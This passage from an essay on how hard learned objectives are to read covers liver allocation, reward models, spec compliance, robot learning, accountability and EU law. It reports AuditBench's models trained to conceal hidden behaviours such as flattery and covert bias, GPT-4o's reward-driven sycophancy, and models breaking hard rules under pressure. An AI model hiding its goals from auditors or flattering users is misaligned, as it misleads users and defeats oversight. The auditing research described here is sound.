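The older patient gets the liver because she is in more danger now and the formula ignores any benefit after the fifth year. This limit has a practical justification, since predictions become less reliable further into the future, but it means the objective leaves out most of what a young person stands to gain.

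The scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients. Death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups, and in the short term fewer patients died while waiting. The five-year limit is a serious flaw if the scheme is meant to save as many years of life as possible, but the results look like a success if it is meant to prevent deaths on the waiting list, whatever the patient's age.

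Critics in The Lancet and the press objected that the score disadvantaged younger patients and some patients with cancer. Cancer is difficult for this kind of score because a patient's liver may still work fairly well while a tumour grows. Such a patient can look safe to leave on the list, although the tumour may eventually make a transplant impossible. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) linked the score's odd results to the need for transparency, arguing that patients and doctors should be able to understand the basis of a decision.

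The service's own statisticians had already been surprised when they tried to update the estimates behind the score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) set out the methods, and a second NHS Blood and Transplant paper with the same title reports that the attempt produced "some unexpected results". These led the team to examine which year's patients served as the baseline for the survival model. The version then in use took the earliest year in the data, and in spring 2021 the service's liver advisory group agreed that the model should use the latest group, from 2013 to 2016. Such an explanation would mean little to most patients, although the choice of baseline could affect their scores.

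NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report* records two later changes to the score. The service updated the estimates on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussions in two of its committees, it set the factor for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although that factor had been statistically significant. So the committees didn't rely on statistical fit alone to decide what should influence who gets a liver. The second change came two months after the letter in The Lancet, but the timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused it.

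The service defended the scheme by its overall results. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not suffer. They concluded that the scheme had met its objectives. This is evidence in its favour, although it comes from the organisation that runs the scheme. It doesn't settle the critics' complaint, because total deaths can fall while one group does worse. Allen and colleagues accept that possibility, and say that the service investigates signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage.

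The dispute continued in medical journals. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe answered a response to their letter in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (2023). In November 2024, the service's researchers replied to a letter, "Communicating the complexity of the transplant benefit score".

In September 2025, seven years after the scheme began, patient groups told a public review that the calculation was "complex and somewhat abstract" and that the weight of each variable "is not clear" (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). They asked for the algorithm to be peer reviewed and presented transparently, and for a monitoring committee that includes patients. They warned that a lack of transparency could damage patients' trust in their doctors and spread misinformation about which groups lose out.

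Some of what they wanted would be easy to provide. The five-year limit takes one sentence to explain, and a 30-year-old patient could see at once why it matters to her. It would be much harder to show her why a particular liver went to someone else. That depends on how her score compares with those of other patients on the list, whose medical details are confidential, and the ranking could change for the next liver. To find out whether the scheme disadvantages people of her age, she would need figures on offers and deaths for the whole waiting list, broken down by age, which the service would have to collect and publish.

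## Objectives learned from human judgements

The patient groups that questioned the liver score could ask for a formula, but chatbot users can't because nobody has written a formula for a good answer. Developers instead ask people to compare answers, then train a neural network, called the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's scores become an objective for training the chatbot.

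### From comparisons to scores

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person, often a crowdworker who follows the developer's guidelines, picks the better one.
3. The developer collects a large number of these choices.
4. A second network, usually built from an existing language model, learns to give the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones.

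The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a prediction. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café. Answer A warns her that the rent is too high, and answer B praises the plan. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, it predicts that people will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%.

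Training then compares the prediction with the actual choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, so confident mistakes are expensive:

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that people choose A | Loss if the person chooses A | Loss if the person chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

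After each batch of comparisons, the training program changes the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

Only the difference between scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73% probability, so a reader can't interpret one score on its own. When Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score the same set of one-word answers, the models' average scores ranged from about −30 to 17.

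The difference in scores also doesn't show why people disagreed. If 73 people in 100 choose A over B, the model learns a gap of about 1, whether everyone found the choice close or 27 people had strong reasons to want B.

### From scores to a chatbot

To train the chatbot, the developer has it write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developer usually also penalises the chatbot for straying too far from the model it started as, much like the penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues studied. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

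new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

β sets the weight of the score relative to the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the café owner's chatbot initially gives the honest answer A 20% of the time and the flattering answer B 80% of the time. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, training raises the share of honest answers to 40% if β is 1 and to 83% if β is 3. The reward model scores the honest answer higher in both cases, but when β is 1 the chatbot still flatters more often than not. To predict the chatbot's behaviour, a reader would need to know the starting model and β as well as the scores.

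Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the human comparisons. The same preferences shape the chatbot, but outsiders have no separate network to examine. Researchers can still work out an implicit reward by comparing the probabilities the chatbot gives its answers before and after training.

The taxi's reward function had two weights, each labelled with a word that passengers know. The ten reward models each have 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and none comes with a list of terms.

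### Inspecting reward models

Christian and colleagues found a way to inspect these networks without reading their parameters. In their 2025 study, they asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every possible answer one token long. A token is a word or a fragment of text, and the models have vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. Two of the models came from the same developer, who had built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama:

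| | Built on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Built on Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest scores | "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "Opportunity" |
| Among the lowest scores | Words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs, "pathologist" | Fragments of computer code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of any token. Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear unusually often in answers that people reject as unsafe, and that the model therefore learns to give the words themselves low scores. Someone who had read only the developer's instructions to the crowdworkers would have had little chance of predicting this.

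The ten models' rankings all correlated positively with one another but differed substantially, even between models from the same developer. The models' values were also not fully consistent internally, as some answers scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst. These included "depends" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). Most models also gave higher scores to more common words.

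People rarely want one-word answers from a chatbot, and the method is hard to extend to longer ones. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring longer answers and found similar patterns, but this search can't cover every possible answer. They also had to use open models, because no major laboratory had publicly released a reward model at the time.

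A 2026 study traced part of the disagreement between reward models to the language models they were built from. The researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons with the same settings. The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, but the rest of the gap persisted.

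The gap between Llama and Gemma largely disappeared with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, but models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. The experiment covered only small models and a few values, but the result means that two companies could buy the same human judgements, follow the same procedure and end up with different objectives. Even if the companies published every comparison, a user could not tell from them what either reward model had learned.

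A more direct approach is to have another language model explain a reward model's scores in plain language. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for three open reward models in *RewardExplainer*. An explanation might be that the reward model favours answers with a concrete example. The researchers test this by adding an example to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing one from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower it.

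After training on the results of such tests, the explaining models produced explanations that passed in both directions 38% to 48% of the time, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method. The edits may have caused some of the failures, since adding an example also makes an answer longer. The explanations were much better at predicting which of two answers the reward model would prefer, with 82% to 92% accuracy, so a user could get a useful prediction from an explanation that names the wrong cause.

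### Searching for hidden behaviour

Users can normally question a chatbot but not its reward model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much an investigator can discover by questioning a chatbot. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours.

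The investigator was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which tried 16 times on each model with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Some of the tools generated many prompts at once:

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A change to the model's internal activity, intended to make it more honest | 22.3% |
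| Results of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Many generated openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Many generated prompts for which the model had to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many generated texts for the model to complete outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The chat-only result probably overstates what an end user would find. The investigator knew that something was wrong, looked for nothing else, had ten guesses and could pretend to be anyone. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. An ordinary user would not see this behaviour unless she posed as one of those researchers. The investigator rarely found it by chat alone, but it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions when it used the tool that made the model write the user's side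 of the conversation.

Chatting with a model was enough to detect behaviours that appear in its ordinary answers, such as flattery. On the hardest models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, so even professional auditors with access to a model's internals could fail.

The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model and is now more than a year old, so a stronger one might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. They implanted the behaviours with example conversations and documents instead of a reward model, so *AuditBench* tests whether people could detect the consequences of a bad objective, but not whether they could identify the objective itself.

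### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A change to the model's training rewards contributed to this visible fault. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

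A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

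OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented scores for the two answers about the café show how such a shift can work:

| Answer | Primary signal | User ratings | Total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | Total with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which warns about the rent | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| B, which praises the plan | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer, yet the system now learns to prefer praise.

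Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so it was poorly suited to exposing the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

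OpenAI then monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback from users. By Sunday the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

So people can notice the effects of a bad objective within days without seeing the objective itself, at least when those effects appear in ordinary conversations. The patients whom Impact Pro passed over had no such opportunity. But OpenAI's users had little chance of working out the cause, because the company had not proactively announced the update and admits that it included too little about the changes in its release notes. OpenAI's account doesn't separate user reports from the findings of its own monitoring, and the company describes its explanation as an early assessment.

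### Specifications in plain language

Users could have learned that the flattery was a fault from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, called a constitution.

Documents that describe how a model should behave are the most promising answer to unreadable objectives. A user can understand a rule against flattery without knowing any mathematics, and she can object to the rule or complain when a chatbot breaks it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework and says the company wants people to be able to understand and help shape AI. A specification can also cover situations missing from the human comparisons used in training. Few users will read a whole specification, though. Anthropic's 2026 constitution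 is about 23,000 words long and takes roughly an hour and a half to read.

A specification describes the goal, however, and the objective can still differ from it. In OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, agreement with the Model Spec is one of several factors the company considers when choosing reward signals. User ratings pulled the model away from the Model Spec even though the document's text had not changed. Testing is therefore needed to establish whether a model follows its specification.

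OpenAI reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec in 72% of its tests, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts based on the specifications of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models did best, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on its own constitution.

Models do worse on harder tests. *BMMS* (2026) pressured models to break rules that the specifications mark as hard constraints. On OpenAI's Model Spec, GPT-4o violated 41.5% of these rules and the newer GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%. Two of Anthropic's Claude models violated only 22.0% and 23.2%, although the Model Spec was never meant for them. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o, because the tested version was sixteen months older than the document, but this problem doesn't apply to GPT-5.5.

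Anthropic's good scores on its own constitution are also hard to interpret, because the constitution seems easier to follow than the Model Spec. Every model in *BMMS* did better on the constitution, including models from companies that had written neither document. A company could raise its compliance rate by writing vaguer or less demanding rules. OpenAI's 87% is consistent with the 31.7% in *BMMS*, since the first figure covers the whole Model Spec and the second covers its strictest rules under pressure. But a user who saw only the 87% would trust the document much more than one who saw only the 31.7%.

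Compliance with vague rules is hard to judge. *SpecEval* notes that the Model Spec contains explicit limits, such as avoiding extremist content, alongside subjective traits, such as empathy and "rational optimism". People will often agree on whether an answer contains extremist content, but they may well disagree on whether praise for a café that is bound to fail is empathetic. OpenAI had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be supportive, among other things, and acknowledged in its first statement on the episode that such qualities can have unintended side effects. *SpecEval* used language models to judge the answers, so its scores depend partly on how those models interpret the wording.

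### Teaching robots what matters

An experiment with a robot arm shows that even a short phrase can mislead people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught the arm to carry a mug across a table by guiding it with their hands. The researchers gave them four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from people, and keep away from electronics, in this case a laptop.

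The robot's learning program represents the objective as a weighted sum of measurements, such as the distance to the laptop, and infers the weights from the demonstrations. People can read this learned objective because the researchers chose and named its terms in advance. But a person who guides the arm past the laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on the mug, and the demonstrations look the same in both cases.

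Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking participants for better demonstrations. Participants received no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned, or were told which aim the robot was uncertain about. After watching the robot, participants often misidentified the aim it had failed to learn, even though they had just heard all four aims. When told which aim was uncertain, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the right one.

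The statement about the distance to the laptop had two reasonable readings. Some participants thought they should show the robot a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer to the laptop than they had without the statement. Others thought they should keep the arm as far away as possible. The average distance score was almost the same with the statement (0.380) as with no guidance (0.378), but the standard deviation rose from 0.062 to 0.137. The average alone would not have shown that people were teaching the robot opposite things.

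Naming the aim improved the learned objective by about 2% of the range of possible scores, while the other two methods made it slightly worse. Much of this advantage came from how the program weighted the demonstrations. When the researchers applied the same weighting to all three methods, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

In a second study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker and colleagues had 12 people choose between pairs of simulated movements instead, and used the Bradley-Terry model to learn from their choices. Naming the uncertain aim again improved the learned objective, and participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. However, they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named aim over the others, and another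 preferred to choose their own balance between the aims.

Simulations suggest this concern was justified. When simulated people attended only to the named aim, the program quickly learned how to handle that aim but learned nothing about how much weight to give it relative to the others. When only one aim was uncertain, performance rose at first and then declined as the questions continued.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the aims and measured success against weights they had set themselves. The results show that people can help a robot recover an objective someone else has chosen, but not whether they could teach it their own objective or recognise from the final weights that it had learned a different one.

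## What the gap means for accountability

Suppose a household robot learns from its owner's demonstrations that its distance from a laptop hardly matters, and later spills coffee on the laptop. The manufacturer can blame the demonstrations, and the owner can reply that nobody told her what the robot had learned. The engineer who chose the terms of the objective may never hear about the accident. Whether anyone is held responsible for the damage depends partly on people's ability to understand the objective and partly on who has the power to demand an explanation.

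### What accountability requires

Accountability has no agreed definition. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that counted 113 different conceptions of it. An influential one in research on algorithms comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an oversight committee, a government department or a journalist (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*). The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum and answer questions, and it may face sanctions. The forum also needs a standard for judging the answers.

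An unreadable objective damages some of these requirements more than others:

| Requirement | In the taxi example | Damage from an unreadable objective |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who answers | The taxi company | Small, because a law or contract can name the company in advance |
| Someone who can question | A passenger, a cyclist or an inspector | Large, because people who can't read the objective don't know what to ask |
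| A standard | A maximum number of crashes per million kilometres | Moderate, because people can judge results without the formula, but only after the taxi has driven |
| Consequences | A fine, compensation or a change to the software | Small for fines and compensation, large for deciding what to change |

Even an objective that users can read does not set a standard for acceptable performance. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes. If it takes 25, the passenger can't reasonably complain, even though 20 was possible. People expect one another to perform well enough, whereas a system trained to maximise a return has no level that counts as enough. A cyclist who reads that the taxi system loses 20 points for a crash still doesn't know whether the company has failed her, unless someone has set a limit for crashes.

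Publishing an objective is not enough for accountability. Cranefield and Oren summarise the work of Jonathan Fox, who found that transparency and accountability do not automatically produce each other. An institution that only releases existing information achieves what he calls opaque transparency. If people can also demand explanations, they get new information and a soft form of accountability. Hard accountability requires the power to impose sanctions or compensation. By this test, X achieved only opaque transparency when it released its ranking code.

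### How responsibility goes missing

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to a "semantic gap" between what designers intend and what they specify. They give three causes: nobody can fully describe a busy street in advance, the system is complex and keeps changing, and it takes over decisions that used to rely on human judgement. For example, drivers sometimes cross a solid line to get around an obstacle, although traffic law forbids it. A designer who specifies only that the car must obey the law has not handled this case well.

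With machine learning, designers no longer have to write a rule for every situation, which seems to close the gap, but they then have to show that the learned behaviour matches their intention. Burton and colleagues describe camera software that gives an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the object a 26% chance of being a person and a 67% chance of being a road sign.

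They argue that the semantic gap leads to a responsibility gap. A person deserves moral blame for an action only if she had enough control for the action to reflect her intentions, and understood the action and its likely consequences. A designer who can't fully specify her intentions may lack that control, and one who can't foresee the system's behaviour may lack that understanding.

How far ignorance excuses the designer depends on the fault. The engineer who set the taxi's crash penalty at 20 could have worked out in four steps that this made a crash every 20 km acceptable. Burton and colleagues write that negligent ignorance is no excuse, so she remains responsible. Suppose instead that she had correctly rewarded arrival at the passenger's address, but every training trip ended at a taxi rank. If the taxi learned to drive to taxi ranks, checking the reward formula would not reveal the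 fault, and her claim that she could not have known would be more plausible. It would still be weak if nobody had tested other destinations.

What counts as an excuse also changes with the available tools. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability for computer systems, and Cooper and colleagues apply them to machine learning:

- **Many hands.** Different people choose the target, the data, the model and the measure of success, often with components from other companies. At CarCorp, for instance, business analysts suggested the cut-off that data scientists then used.
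- **"Bugs".** Developers treat errors as inevitable. If a skin-cancer detector is 94% accurate, its maker can call each of the 60 mistakes in 1,000 diagnoses expected.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the software, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming a bullet for a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies own software but use its terms of service to deny responsibility for harm.

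Cooper and colleagues do not think these barriers are permanent. As debugging tools improve, an error once called "inevitable" can come to count as negligence. They also consider it technically possible to trace harms through components supplied by many companies. The same reasoning applies to objectives. Once a simple check for lenient crash penalties exists, a company that doesn't use it has less of an excuse.

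Compensation raises a separate problem. Under English law, if an employed taxi driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can usually claim from the employer without proving that the employer did anything wrong. If software replaces the driver, the cyclist can't claim this way, because software is not a legal person and so can't commit the wrong for which the employer would be liable. Burton and colleagues call this the liability gap. The cyclist would have to show that the company itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or monitoring the system, which is harder to prove when the system's objective is unreadable. Burton and colleagues propose that the law should be neutral between people and technology, so that it doesn't give companies a perverse incentive to choose one over the other.

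Legislators can close the liability gap without making learned systems easier to understand. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. A cyclist hit by such a car gets compensation, but nobody has to tell her why it hit her or what the manufacturer will change.

As Strandburg (2019) notes in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas call a decision process inscrutable if its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". A reward model is inscrutable in this sense, though the taxi's formula is not. Selbst and Barocas also argue that understanding a model's rules doesn't show whether they are justified. To judge that, people need a record of the choices behind the model.

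### What a written objective exposes

However, the reasons behind human decisions are also hard to inspect. A manager who rejects a job applicant may not know her own motives, and nobody can rerun her decision with a different applicant. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein argue that regulators could examine an algorithm much more thoroughly if companies had to keep its data and design choices. According to Chicago Booth, they expect this to give authorities more insight than is possible with human decisions. They concede that storing the data is expensive and that companies will resist revealing how their algorithms work.

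Joshua Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that outsiders can always study a system through its purpose, design and results, even if its internal workings are complicated. He adds that whoever decided the system was fit for use can explain why. In his view, systems become black boxes largely because powerful organisations keep them closed.

Using an algorithm to make decisions also forces people to make choices they could otherwise avoid. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, argue that having to state an objective may expose trade-offs that policymakers had left implicit. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle gives the example of emergency business loans during the pandemic. Officials could set rules for the loans without deciding whether they mainly wanted to save jobs or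 get the money back. To use an algorithm, they would have to specify how much weight to give each aim, even if the weights were equal.

Equal weights can hide a choice too. Suppose one firm has 200 employees and a 50% chance of repaying, and another has 20 employees and a 95% chance. The score is the number of employees plus the probability of repayment:

| Unit for employees | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Who gets the loan |
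|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.2 + 0.95 = 1.15 | The larger firm |
| Thousands | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.02 + 0.95 = 0.97 | The smaller firm |

Both versions weight the aims equally, but changing the unit changes who gets the money. Someone could notice this and object if they had the full formula, but not if they knew only that the weights were equal.

Coyle's main example is the algorithm that produced British school grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. Teachers submitted predicted grades and ranked their pupils, but the algorithm gave most weight to each school's results in earlier years. If a teacher predicted four top grades in a class of 20, at a school where one pupil in 20 usually got the top grade, an algorithm that reproduced the school's record would award one. The other three pupils would miss the top grade however good they were. The algorithm left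 out small classes because they had too little data, so affluent private schools with small classes escaped the downgrading. After a few days of protest, the government gave everyone the grades their teachers had predicted.

The goal had been to prevent grade inflation. Coyle argues that if the government had announced this goal in advance, statisticians might have warned that holding each school to its past results would be unfair to its best pupils. This supports the view that written objectives expose trade-offs. But the pupils protested because they had seen their grades, and the details of the algorithm came out only later.

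Coyle also doubts that exposing trade-offs is always good. People who disagree about whether prison should punish or rehabilitate can still agree on sentencing guidelines, and having to state a single aim for an algorithm could break that agreement. Where people distrust the police or the courts, she expects clearer objectives to do little until those institutions become more trustworthy.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A written objective makes a designer more responsible for problems that someone could have calculated from it, such as a crash penalty that is too small. It adds much less responsibility when a system learns a different goal or when the objective is itself a huge network, so the arguments for a responsibility gap are stronger in those cases. A written objective can also protect its owner, as when UnitedHealth defended its health score to regulators by saying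 that it predicted cost as intended.

A court can judge whether a human driver was careful without knowing how she weighed speed against safety. Regulators could likewise judge a driverless taxi company by its crashes. This works when harm is visible and someone counts it, but it works badly for decisions such as loan rejections, where each applicant sees only her own case and cannot tell a faulty objective from an unlucky decision.

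### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered what a company must tell someone in that position. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The judgment describes the long dispute that followed.

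The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it could withhold further information as a trade secret. The court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had told CK her score and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but this did not let her understand how it had produced the score.

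The company disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. The new court noticed that the information CK had received showed that she had very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refusal had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

This court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list was long:

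- the personal data used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex the calculation, the company had to explain the process so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. The Court added that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would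 have changed the result. The company also had to explain why the real assessment differed from the favourable one it had shown CK.

An invented score shows how such an explanation could work. Suppose a company rates three facts about each customer from 0 to 100 and averages them, and the operator requires an average of 45. A customer gets 40 for her age, 30 for her address and 50 for how long she has lived there:

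(40 + 30 + 50) / 3 = 40

If her address had earned 45 points instead of 30, her average would have been 45. The company could tell her that she would have got the contract if she had lived in a higher-rated district. She could object that her neighbours' debts are not evidence of her own. She could not have made this argument from the phrase "equal weighting", and she could have made it from the formula only if she also had all the ratings.

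But this explanation of the decision would not tell the customer the score's objective, which could be to predict unpaid bills, late payments or something else. Two companies with different targets could give her the same explanation. The Court did not say whether the "principles" that a company must explain include what it designed the score to predict.

Advice based on such comparisons can also fail. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who learns that paying off her debts would change the model's answer. If her circumstances differ greatly from those in the training data, a loan officer might still refuse her.

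The Court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain just by declaring its formula secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The Court therefore ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

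An authority or judge can therefore examine the formula, while the customer gets an explanation she can use. This is more realistic than expecting everyone to read formulas, but it was slow for CK. More than five years after she won a final ruling, her case went back to Vienna for the local court to apply the judgment.

### What EU law makes companies write down

Two newer laws require companies to describe objectives even if nobody has complained. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The company that develops such a system must document the system's objective, the reasons for its main design choices, and any trade-offs the company made to meet the Act's requirements.

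An honest record of a system's objective could be very useful. From the single word "cost" in the health score's record, an inspector would have learned what hospital staff had failed to notice. But an inspector would learn almost nothing from the entry "human preference" for a chatbot that learned from people's choices between answers, even though it would be just as accurate.

The company must keep the file for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for it, and both they and the authorities must respect confidentiality. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the company assesses its own compliance, so no outsider has to read the file before the system goes on sale. People affected by a decision don't get the file. Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision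 and the decision's main elements, but they must request it from the organisation that used the system.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users, in plain language in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems. Platforms must name the most important criteria, give reasons for their relative importance and explain any options users have to change the parameters. Small companies are exempt.

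Article 27 of the Digital Services Act does not require platforms to disclose exact weights. In 2018, for example, Facebook could have written that reactions counted more than likes because they took more effort, without revealing how much more. The Act gives the European Commission more access than it gives users, because the Commission can order the largest platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems.

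Early enforcement concentrated on other duties. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million for misleading blue check marks, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Recommender transparency was part of a settlement with the shopping site AliExpress, whose commitments the Commission made binding in June 2025. Such commitments can improve what a platform publishes, but they don't show whether its users understand it.

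### Reward Reports

Files and terms of service describe a system at one moment, although companies keep changing their systems. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that designers update throughout a system's life. It has six sections:

| Section | What it asks about the objective |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and between which dates does this reward function apply? |
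| Optimisation intent | What is the goal? Which measures are in the reward, which do designers only monitor, and why? What reward hacking has occurred before? |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests does the system affect, and can they contest its decisions? |
| Implementation | How did designers build the reward, scale its terms and measure them? |
| Evaluation | How did they test the system, and do the tests predict its behaviour in real use? |
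| System maintenance | When will they review the report, what events would trigger an earlier review, and what has changed? |

The section on intent covers much of what a formula leaves out. Designers must describe the goal in words and list their performance measures separately, including those they used for tuning but did not include in the reward. For the taxi, they would have to state that passengers want to arrive, and a reader could then see that the reward has no term for arrival. They would also have to explain why they monitor some outcomes without rewarding them. The log of changes could have shown ChatGPT's users that OpenAI had added their thumbs-up ratings to its training rewards before the model began to flatter them.

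Gilbert and colleagues tried the format on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Their report lists three possible goals: keeping up a reasonable conversation, learning from users' feedback, and combining the two within safety limits. They add that any of these might take priority later and that some measures of success are still undecided. The measures include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and the output of programs that screen for unsafe messages, sensitive topics and hostile users.

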